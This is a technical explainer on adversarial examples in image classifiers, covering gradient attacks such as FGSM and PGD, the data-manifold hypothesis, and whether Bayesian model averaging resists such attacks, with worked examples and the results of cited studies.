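# Adversarial Examples as Off-Manifold Inputs, and Whether Bayesian Model Averaging Resists Gradient-Based Attacks

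## What are adversarial examples, the data manifold and Bayesian model averaging?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The best-known examples are images. The altered copy looks the same as the original to a person, but the classifier, which labeled the original correctly, gives the copy a wrong label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and later work found it across vision and language tasks. It matters most in safety-critical uses such as cars or face recognition.

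Researchers still disagree about why such inputs exist. One geometric explanation is that natural images occupy only a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Training determines a network's behaviour only on that surface, and the attacker's change moves the image off it. Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many networks that fit the training data about equally well but differ elsewhere. If the geometric explanation is right, this average might behave better just off the manifold than any single network does.

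### Attacks and attackers

Take a classifier with weights $w$ that turns an image $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values, into a probability for each class. The loss $L(x, y, w)$ measures how badly the classifier does on the true label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to $y$. An attack searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most within a budget $\epsilon$:

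$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y,\, w)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed both attack and defence around this maximisation. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly but $x + \delta$ incorrectly, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example. The budget $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, which is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

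Most experiments use the infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. An infinity-norm budget of 0.3 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 0.3. The 2-norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A 2-norm budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. For example, shifting all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.3 gives a 2-norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

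Three image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, both in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels, while CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs at 32 by 32. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual infinity-norm radii are 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) adopt these radii as the most common ones and note that they are large enough to make standard models fail completely. A change of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, can fairly be called imperceptible, but that description understates a change of 0.3. Radii above 0.5 make little sense because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by that much can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

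Solving the maximisation exactly is out of reach for a deep network, so attackers approximate it with gradients. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens, and the same backpropagation that trains the network computes it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

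$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y, w)\big)$$

The sign appears because of the infinity norm, which lets each pixel change by up to $\epsilon$ independently. For small changes the loss is roughly linear, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$, so the best attack moves every pixel the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which can be large even when each entry is small. If each of 784 pixels has a slope of only 0.01, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.3$ raises the loss by about 2.35, enough to take the probability of the true class from 0.90 to under 0.09 if the loss really were linear. Under a 2-norm constraint, the best linear step follows the gradient, rescaled to length $\epsilon$. In either case, attackers clip the result so that every pixel stays within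 the legal range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

A single gradient step is often enough to fool a network. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy on clean test images, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM at radius 0.3. In one of the tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. This high confidence in wrong answers is much of the reason a Bayesian remedy looks attractive.

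Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y, w))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. For the infinity norm, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and between 7 and 20 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, usually starting from a random point in the allowed region. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is unproven, and they tested it on single networks.

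The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images that the model still classifies correctly. A high score under a weak attack is little evidence of robustness, because a stronger attack might have found adversarial examples that the weak one missed.

An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can therefore compute exact gradients. Against a Bayesian neural network, Feng and colleagues also let this attacker draw samples from the distribution over weights. A transfer attacker has no access to the target, only a rough idea of its architecture and training data. This attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it, and hopes the altered images also fool the target. Transferred attacks are usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network by training it on attacked images.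 Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step white-box PGD attack and 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy.

A gradient-free attacker can submit images to the target model and see its outputs, but not its gradients. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by testing each pixel separately, but for a 784-pixel image this takes nearly 800 queries per step. Transfer and gradient-free attacks belong in any evaluation because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist all around the input. A masked model resists FGSM and PGD but is vulnerable to attacks that don't use its gradients.

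### The data manifold

An MNIST digit is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Almost every point in that space is noise, so choosing pixel values at random would practically never produce a 7. Real digits vary in far fewer ways. A writer can slant or thicken the stroke, stretch or shift the figure, or open or close a loop. Each of these changes alters many pixels together, in a pattern determined by the digit's shape.

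The manifold hypothesis expresses this observation geometrically by assuming that natural data lie on or near a smooth surface of low dimension $k$, the data manifold, inside the full space of dimension $d$. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes the defining property of a manifold as local, meaning that $k$ coordinates are enough to describe the neighbourhood of any point on it, even though the whole surface may curve through many more dimensions. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube is two-dimensional in this sense, although it occupies three-dimensional space.

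At any point on the manifold, the directions that stay along it (to first order) form the tangent space, and the directions perpendicular to all of them form the normal space. For a smooth manifold, these spaces have $k$ and $d-k$ dimensions. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) uses them to set up its analysis of attacks. Any small change to an image splits into a tangent part and a normal part. Thickening the stroke of a 3 is close to a tangent move, since the result is another plausible 3. Scattering faint grey over the background is mostly a normal move, because writing with a pen doesn't produce that pattern. The number $d-k$ is the codimension, and the higher it is, the more directions lead off the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) made codimension central to the subject.

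Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated $k$ for real images from how quickly the distance from an image to its neighbours grows between the nearest and those farther away, a rate that depends on the dimension of the surface. They got 7 to 13 for MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they counted. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image, they got only 26 to 43.

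A later method gives much larger estimates. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Very near the manifold, the direction that removes noise points almost straight back at it, so many such directions together span the normal space. The number of independent directions is the codimension, and subtracting it from $d$ gives $k$. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this method estimates 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and that the nearest-neighbour figures are severe underestimates.

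Both methods had passed tests on artificial data of known dimension. Pope and colleagues estimated about 10 for generated dog pictures with ten free inputs, and Stanczuk and colleagues estimated 11 and 51 for spheres of dimension 10 and 50. The true dimension for digits is unknown, but most directions leave the manifold under either estimate. Even at 152 dimensions, the codimension is 632, so about four out of five independent directions at a 9 lead off the manifold.

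The manifold hypothesis is an idealisation, and Pope and colleagues call it controversial. One refinement, that images lie on several separate manifolds rather than a single one, seems well supported. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that common image collections fall into disconnected pieces, roughly one for each class, and that the estimated dimension differs between classes in every collection tested except one of house numbers. Real images also contain noise, which gives each manifold some thickness, so how far an image lies off the manifold is a matter of degree.

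### Bayesian model averaging

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights. Many other settings would fit the training data just as well, and the chosen one carries no record of them. Bayesian inference keeps them all, weighted by plausibility. It starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights fixed before any data arrive, usually a broad bell curve centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior:

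$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

With cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood equals the total training loss. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) observe in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that ordinary training is therefore a crude special case of Bayesian inference, in which a single point at the posterior's peak replaces the whole posterior.

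A Bayesian neural network classifies a new image by averaging the class probabilities over the posterior. The exact average is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so practitioners draw $M$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior and take the mean:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

Bayesian model averaging averages the predictions of models drawn from the posterior, and the result is the predictive mean. Feng and colleagues use 100 draws to classify an image. To fool such a model, an attacker has to change which class has the highest average probability, regardless of what any single draw predicts.

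The hard part is obtaining the draws. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the methods for this into those that sample from the posterior and those that use optimisation to fit an approximation to it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a sampling method. It treats the negative log posterior as the height of a landscape over the space of weights, with more probable weights lying lower. HMC starts a particle at the current weights, gives it a random push and simulates its motion in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient of the loss over the entire training set. The particle's final position becomes the proposed next draw, and an accept-or-reject test corrects for the error introduced by the small steps. If the chain runs long enough, it yields draws from the true posterior.

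Running HMC long enough takes a great deal of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 specialised processors for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. Each draw took 70,248 steps, and the 720 draws they kept, plus the warm-up, took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training over the data. Even then, no test can confirm that the chain has covered the posterior. Their separate chains gave closely matching spreads for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but for some individual weights the chains had clearly not explored the same regions. HMC is the reference method because nothing better exists, and it is practical only for small networks.

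Variational inference (VI) gives up exactness for speed. The user picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior, which amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The left-hand term rewards fit to the data. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. The common mean-field version gives every weight an independent bell curve, so drawing a sample takes very little computation. However, this approximation cannot represent a posterior with several separate peaks, or one in which weights vary together. A newer variant, function-space VI, applies the same idea to the functions that the network computes instead of to its weights.

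Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) needs even less computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. It is normally turned off after training, but MC dropout leaves it on, so each pass of the same image uses a different subset of units. The outputs are then treated as posterior draws. Feng and colleagues class MC dropout as a simple form of variational inference. Its distribution over weights comes from randomly switching off units in one trained network, so it does not explore the posterior broadly.

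Izmailov and colleagues measured how closely several methods that need less compute than HMC reproduce its predictions. They recorded how often each method's top class matches HMC's, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the test images. They tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on copies corrupted with noise, blur and similar distortions. One of the methods, the deep ensemble, averages the predictions of 50 ordinary networks trained separately.

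| Compared with HMC | Same top class, clean | Distance, clean | Same top class, corrupted | Distance, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field VI | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

On all four measures, mean-field VI covers less than half the distance from a single ordinary network to a fresh run of HMC. The gaps also widen on the corrupted images, which are further from the training data, where attackers work. The comparison does not include MC dropout. Whether a variational or dropout network resists an attack is therefore weak evidence of how the exact posterior would perform.

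### Two kinds of uncertainty

An average of several networks can be unsure for different reasons, and the entropy of its prediction separates them. Entropy, written $H$, measures how spread out a set of class probabilities is: zero when one class has all the probability, and one bit when two classes share it equally. For a Bayesian network the entropy of the predictive mean splits exactly into two parts:

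$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big] + I(y; w)$$

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy of the individual networks is the data uncertainty, which remains within each network, for example when a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9. The mutual information $I(y; w)$ is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and appears as disagreement among the sampled networks.

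Suppose the posterior consists of two equally weighted networks, and there are two classes. On a smudged image, both networks give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The average is also 0.5 and 0.5, so the total entropy is one bit, all of it data uncertainty. On a strange image, one network gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99. The average and total entropy are the same as before, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic uncertainty. A single network could not have revealed this uncertainty, because each one's prediction is confident.

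Now suppose an attacker finds a change that leads both networks to give 0.99 to the same wrong class. The total entropy is 0.08 bits, the mutual information is zero, and the average is as confidently wrong as either network alone. Disagreement protects the model only on inputs where it occurs, so an attacker can look for inputs that fool both networks in the same way.

Advocates of Bayesian networks have hoped that averaging would protect against adversarial examples in two ways. First, the networks in the posterior agree on the data manifold because they are fitted to the same data, but they might disagree off it, making the average uncertain on adversarial examples instead of confidently wrong. Second, the networks' loss gradients might point off the manifold in opposing directions and cancel in the average, leaving a gradient-based attacker with no gradient to follow. Carbone and colleagues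 turned this second idea into a theorem.

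## Why would a small perturbation leave the data manifold?

Both hopes for Bayesian averaging depend on the attacker's change taking the image off the data manifold. The reason to expect this is that the training loss depends only on the network's output on the manifold, where every training example lies. If that output is right everywhere on the manifold, its slope along the manifold is also right, because that slope depends only on outputs at neighbouring points on the manifold. The slope in a normal direction also depends on outputs off the manifold, where there are no training examples. Networks that fit the data equally well can therefore have very different normal slopes, and if the slope is steep, a small step away from a natural image is enough to cause an error.

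### The zero-loss argument

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, turn this into a lemma. Suppose the manifold $\mathcal{M}$ is smooth and closed, and a network has zero loss at every point of it. A step along the manifold leaves the loss at zero, so the loss gradient has no tangent component and only its normal component can remain:

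$$\nabla_x L = \nabla_x^{\perp} L \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

A gradient-based attack needs a nonzero gradient. If the data filled the input space near a point of $\mathcal{M}$, there would be no normal directions there and the gradient would be zero. So if the network is vulnerable to gradient-based attacks at that point, the manifold must have fewer dimensions than the input space near it.

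A low-dimensional data manifold is necessary for this kind of vulnerability but not sufficient. It allows slopes normal to the manifold but does not make them steep. Bortolussi and colleagues note that a network can be safe at many points of such a manifold.

They also show that fitting the data leaves the normal slopes free. Any smooth function on the manifold can be extended to the surrounding space with any choice of normal derivatives, and an infinitely wide network can match the extended function and its slopes arbitrarily closely. So for any normal slope at a given point, some setting of the weights fits the data perfectly and has that slope, and another fits equally well and has the opposite slope, which matters for the cancellation argument. The result establishes that these networks exist but doesn't show which of them training finds.

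Taken literally, the zero-loss assumption rules out any loss gradient at the data points, even in directions normal to the manifold. The usual losses cannot be negative, so a point with zero loss is a minimum, where a smooth loss has no slope in any direction. An attacker would have no gradient to follow from a data point, even if the network made errors a tiny step away. Networks trained with cross-entropy still have a gradient there because their loss becomes small without reaching zero. With two classes, this gradient is the gradient of the network's output times a small factor, and FGSM discards the factor's size by taking the sign. The argument is more useful as the claim that the data constrain the output's slopes along the manifold but not normal to it.

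### A line in the plane

Take inputs with two coordinates and suppose all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, with the positive class to the right of the origin and the negative class to the left. The classifier computes a score, the logit,

$$z = 4x_1 + a\,x_2$$

and gives the positive class probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weight $a$ has no effect on the line, so every value of $a$ fits the data equally well. Gradient descent doesn't change it either, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ contains the factor $x_2$, which is zero for every training example.

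At the point (1, 0) the logit is 4 and the classifier is 98% sure of the right answer. The distance to the nearest error is $4/\sqrt{16 + a^2}$. With $a = 0$ the decision boundary stands upright at $x_1 = 0$, a distance of 1 away. With $a = -10$ the boundary leans over and passes through (0.86, 0.34), only 0.37 away. Now add more coordinates that are zero for all the data, each with its own weight:

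| Normal directions | Size of weight on each | Distance to error, 2-norm | Distance to error, infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

High codimension gives the attacker more directions in which small slopes can add up. A hundred slopes of 10 reduce the distance to the nearest error from 0.37 to 0.04. But in the 2-norm, a hundred slopes of 1 are no worse than a single slope of 10, and a hundred slopes of zero do no harm. Many small slopes can do more harm under the infinity norm, which limits each coordinate separately.

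The example also shows how the argument weakens when the loss is not exactly zero. The loss at (1, 0) is 0.018, and its gradient has a tangent component because moving left along the line makes the classifier less sure. This component is 37% of the gradient's length with one normal direction of weight 10, and 4% with a hundred such directions. An attack on a good but imperfect classifier should therefore move mostly off the manifold, and more so when the slope is steep in many normal directions.

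### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, work out the geometry of tilted boundaries for linear classifiers. Their baseline is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary cuts the segment between the two averages in half at right angles. They then measure the angle between this classifier's weight vector and another's. If the other classifier's boundary still passes near the midpoint, the angle determines the strength of the adversarial examples, and the distance from a class average to the boundary shrinks with the cosine of the angle. In the line example with averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a weight of −10 tilts the boundary by 68 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.37. The hundred steep directions tilt it by almost 88 degrees.

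If the data don't vary in the direction of the tilt, tilting the boundary multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no image changes class at any angle short of 90 degrees. A little variation in that direction reduces accuracy only slightly. For Gaussian data whose variance in the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of 0.2% of images.

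Tanay and Griffin proposed this to replace Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny pixel changes add up simply because images have many pixels. They objected that the score of the original image also grows with the number of pixels. When they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before.

They also built a dataset with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half, depending on the class. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, learned to ignore the noise and gave every pixel in the right half equal weight. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the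 classes. Every image has 5,000 normal directions, so the dataset is a clear example of high codimension without the vulnerability.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The strongest penalty gave an angle of about 4 degrees and the weakest about 83, while test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With a weak penalty, the SVM corrected its last few training errors by tilting along directions in which the images barely vary. Its slope stayed at zero along the 145 or so directions in which they don't vary at all, because tilting there cannot correct any training error.

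Tanay and Griffin suspected that a nonlinear version of tilting causes the adversarial examples of deep networks, but they tested only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on attacked images works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

### The tube around the manifold

A curved manifold has no single tilt angle, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the problem using a tube, the set of all points within $\epsilon$ of the manifold. A classifier that resists every attack of size $\epsilon$ on every natural image must classify every point in the tube correctly. The tube has all $d$ dimensions even if the manifold has few, and a training set covers very little of it.

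To see how little, put a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each of $n$ training points and suppose the classifier is right inside every ball. This is an idealised version of training on attacked images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, as long as the tube is too thin to run into itself, the balls fill at most this share of it:

$$\frac{n\,V_d\,\epsilon^{d}}{V_{d-k}\,\epsilon^{d-k}\,\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal{M})}$$

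Here $V_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions, and $\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal{M})$ is the manifold's $k$-dimensional volume. The numerator is the combined volume of the balls if none overlap, and the denominator is a lower bound on the volume of the tube. For a fixed number of training points, the share falls towards zero as the codimension grows.

Even when the training set is dense enough for the balls to cover the whole manifold, they fill almost none of the tube. For a flat two-dimensional patch with training points on a regular grid of that density, the bound is $\pi/d$, or 0.4% in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. For a ten-dimensional patch, which is within the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for MNIST, it is about three billionths.

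These volumes are less alarming for classifiers that behave well outside the balls, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier. It copies the label of the closest training image, and moving straight off the manifold hardly changes which image is closest. In the line example, its boundary stays upright near $x_1 = 0$ however many normal directions there are. For two parallel flat patches, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a learner with guarantees only inside the balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier to classify the whole tube correctly. For $k = 10$, that is a factor of 32. The danger of high codimension therefore depends on how a classifier labels points away from the data.

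### Dimples

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) trained a neural network to separate red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard on a horizontal sheet inside a cube, with the sheet representing the data manifold. The decision boundary was a nearly horizontal surface that stayed close to the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones. It did not form the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters.

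Shamir and colleagues attribute the boundary's dimpled shape to two phases of training. A randomly initialised boundary might pass well above the sheet over some region, so that all the clusters there fall on one side and those of one class are misclassified. Training pulls the boundary down towards the misclassified clusters and does nothing at the others. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pulls it up in the same way. After a few passes over the data, the boundary lies close to the sheet everywhere, which they call clinging. In a slower second phase, it bends around individual clusters and forms the dimples. If the output is steep in the vertical direction, a shallow dimple is enough to classify a cluster with confidence, so they expect training to tend to produce steep slopes in that direction. An adversarial example is then a point just on the other side of the nearest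 dimple.

This would explain why the attacker's change usually looks like noise rather than the target class. Moving towards real images of the target class means moving along the manifold, while the short path across the decision boundary is roughly perpendicular to the manifold. A small step in a random perpendicular direction changes all the pixels slightly.

The dimpled manifold model also offers an explanation for a puzzling experiment that Ilyas and colleagues ran in 2019. They altered images, such as pictures of cats, so that a network assigned them to another class, then trained a second network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The second network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. In the dimpled manifold model, the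 first network's boundary passes slightly below the cat images, and the attack moves each one across it. The second network has to put its boundary between the altered images and the image manifold, about where the first network's boundary was. Shamir and colleagues think the two explanations are compatible and that the non-robust features correspond to directions off the manifold.

The direct evidence for the two phases comes from small cases. Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on data along a line in the plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions, and watched the decision boundary first cling to the data and then form dimples. No one can draw the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network, so they instead tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. It fell quickly in the first few passes over the data and then fluctuated. That fits the model,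 but the distance was already small before training began, and one can infer little about the boundary's shape from an average distance.

### Weights that training never changes

In the dimpled manifold model, training favours steep normal slopes. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that in one setting the slopes are there from the start and training merely fails to remove them. Their network has $m$ hidden neurons,

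$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

and classifies $x$ by the sign of $N(x)$. The first-layer weights $w_i$ start as random Gaussian vectors with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate, a standard choice. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and stay fixed. All the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin with codimension $\ell$.

The proof generalises what happened to $a$ in the line example. Each gradient step changes $w_i$ by a combination of training inputs, all of which lie in the subspace. The part of $w_i$ normal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value for as long as training runs. If $k$ neurons are active at a data point $x_0$ (here $k$ counts neurons, not dimensions), the normal part of the output's gradient satisfies

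$$\left\|\nabla_x^{\perp} N(x_0)\right\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. For 784 inputs, a 32-dimensional subspace and half the neurons active, the normal slope is at least 0.49, and a matching upper bound puts it below 0.98. At the lower figure, a straight-line estimate has a change of length 2 cancelling an output of 1. Melamed and colleagues consider inputs whose coordinates have sizes around 1, which in 784 dimensions have length about 28.

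A steep slope does not guarantee an error nearby, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. A second theorem therefore constructs the change explicitly. It adds up the normal parts of the weights of all neurons that push the output towards the wrong class and subtracts those of the neurons that push it towards the right one. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so moving in this direction raises the input of every neuron in the first group and lowers it for the second. The direction is the same for every data point, up to a choice of sign that depends on the predicted class. The length needed to flip the prediction is at most

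$$8\sqrt{2}\; N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

with $N(x_0)$ taken as its absolute value and $k'$ counting the active neurons that push towards the wrong class. For data points on the margin, the ones the network classifies least confidently, the output grows only like a power of $\log d$, while the length of an image grows like $\sqrt{d}$. In high enough dimension, the change is tiny by comparison.

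This theorem applies only in very high dimensions, because the proof requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. That allows three hidden neurons with 784 inputs, and about 200 with the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their technique, and the bound on the slope does not require it. The constants are too loose to predict the size of the change for a real network, so the theorem is best read as describing how that size scales.

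If the normal slope is left over from initialisation, smaller initial weights should shrink it in proportion. Weight decay should also shrink it, because it multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each step. Melamed and colleagues prove both. With decay strength $\lambda$ and step size $\eta$, the upper bound on the normal slope after $T$ steps is multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. They then trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, dividing the initial first-layer weights by increasingly large factors. As the initial weights shrank, the perturbation required for a successful PGD attack grew when the attack was unrestricted or confined to normal directions. It hardly changed when the attack was confined to the data subspace, as expected if only the leftover slopes had shrunk.

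### What real training changes

Weight decay could remove the leftover slopes, but at ordinary settings it may take too long. Shamir and colleagues used a step size of 0.02 and a decay strength of 0.01 in their small experiments, which shrinks a weight that nothing else changes by 0.02% per step. At these settings, it would take about 18,000 steps with 784 inputs to reduce the normal slope to $1/\sqrt{d}$, the level at which Melamed and colleagues consider the network safe. A penalty on the weights also limits the slope only in the classifier's input coordinates. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the MNIST images so that every direction had equal variance and then trained a well-regularised SVM, the boundary tilted by almost 90 degrees. The classifier got 98.5% of ordinary test images right, but changes of around $10^{-18}$ could fool it.

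Normal slopes can also be modest without special effort. Bortolussi and colleagues fitted ordinary networks to a curve defined along a line in the plane. The average slope across the line was 0.43 with 16 hidden neurons and 0.12 with 512, while the average slope along the line stayed near 1.5. This is the mildest possible test because there is only one normal direction, but it shows that training doesn't always produce steep normal slopes when the data allow them.

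Zero loss is the weakest assumption in the argument. The ordinary MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues got 0.8% of clean test digits wrong, so it already made errors on or very near the manifold, and an attacker might reach some of them without leaving it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves for a simple dataset that the error rate bounds the average distance to the nearest error. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, so the manifold has 499 dimensions and all but one of the directions at any point run along it. On such a surface, even rare errors are close to most points. The estimates for the digit manifold range from 7 to 152 dimensions, so the effect should be weaker there, and how much of a real attack runs along the manifold has to be measured.

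Curvature causes a different difficulty. On a flat subspace, a direction that is normal at one data point is normal at all of them, so training never changes the weights in that direction. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image can be tangent at another, where the training data do constrain the slope. Real image data are both curved and noisy. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, with the rest spread thinly over the others. Training should change the slopes in those low-variance directions slowly rather than leave them unchanged. They leave the curved case as an open problem.

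Transfer attacks are harder to explain by leftover random slopes. In the two-layer theorem, the direction that fools a network depends on its initial weights. Two independently initialised networks would therefore have unrelated directions, and an attack computed on one should have little effect on the other. But real attacks do transfer between separately trained networks, though they become weaker. Some of the slope normal to the manifold must therefore come from the data or the architecture, as it does in Tanay and Griffin's overfitted SVMs, where the tilt follows directions in which the images vary only slightly. Shamir and colleagues name transfer as the main open problem for their model and hope that the shape of the image manifold, which all the networks share, will explain it.

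## Do measured adversarial examples lie off the manifold?

Testing the off-manifold explanation requires a description of the manifold, and nobody has one for photographs. Researchers instead generate artificial images with a process they control, or fit a generative model to real images and treat its output as the manifold. Most of these tests find that adversarial examples do lie off the manifold. It is harder to show that they fool the classifier because they lie off it, and the argument that Bayesian model averaging would help depends on that causal claim.

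### Distance to a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset called FONTS whose manifold they knew exactly. Each 28-by-28 image shows a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. These settings form the image's latent code $z$, from which a differentiable decoder draws the image. Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on the images and attacked 1,000 test images with an iterated gradient attack at an infinity-norm radius of 0.3.

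To measure how far an adversarial image $\tilde{x}$ had moved from the manifold, they searched for the latent code whose image came closest to it:

$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{dec}(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z} = \arg\min_{z} \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - \tilde{x}\|_2$$

The search kept the letter and typeface fixed and varied only the six numbers that set the transformation. It almost always ended at the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the length of the attacker's change, as it would be if the change were perpendicular to the manifold.

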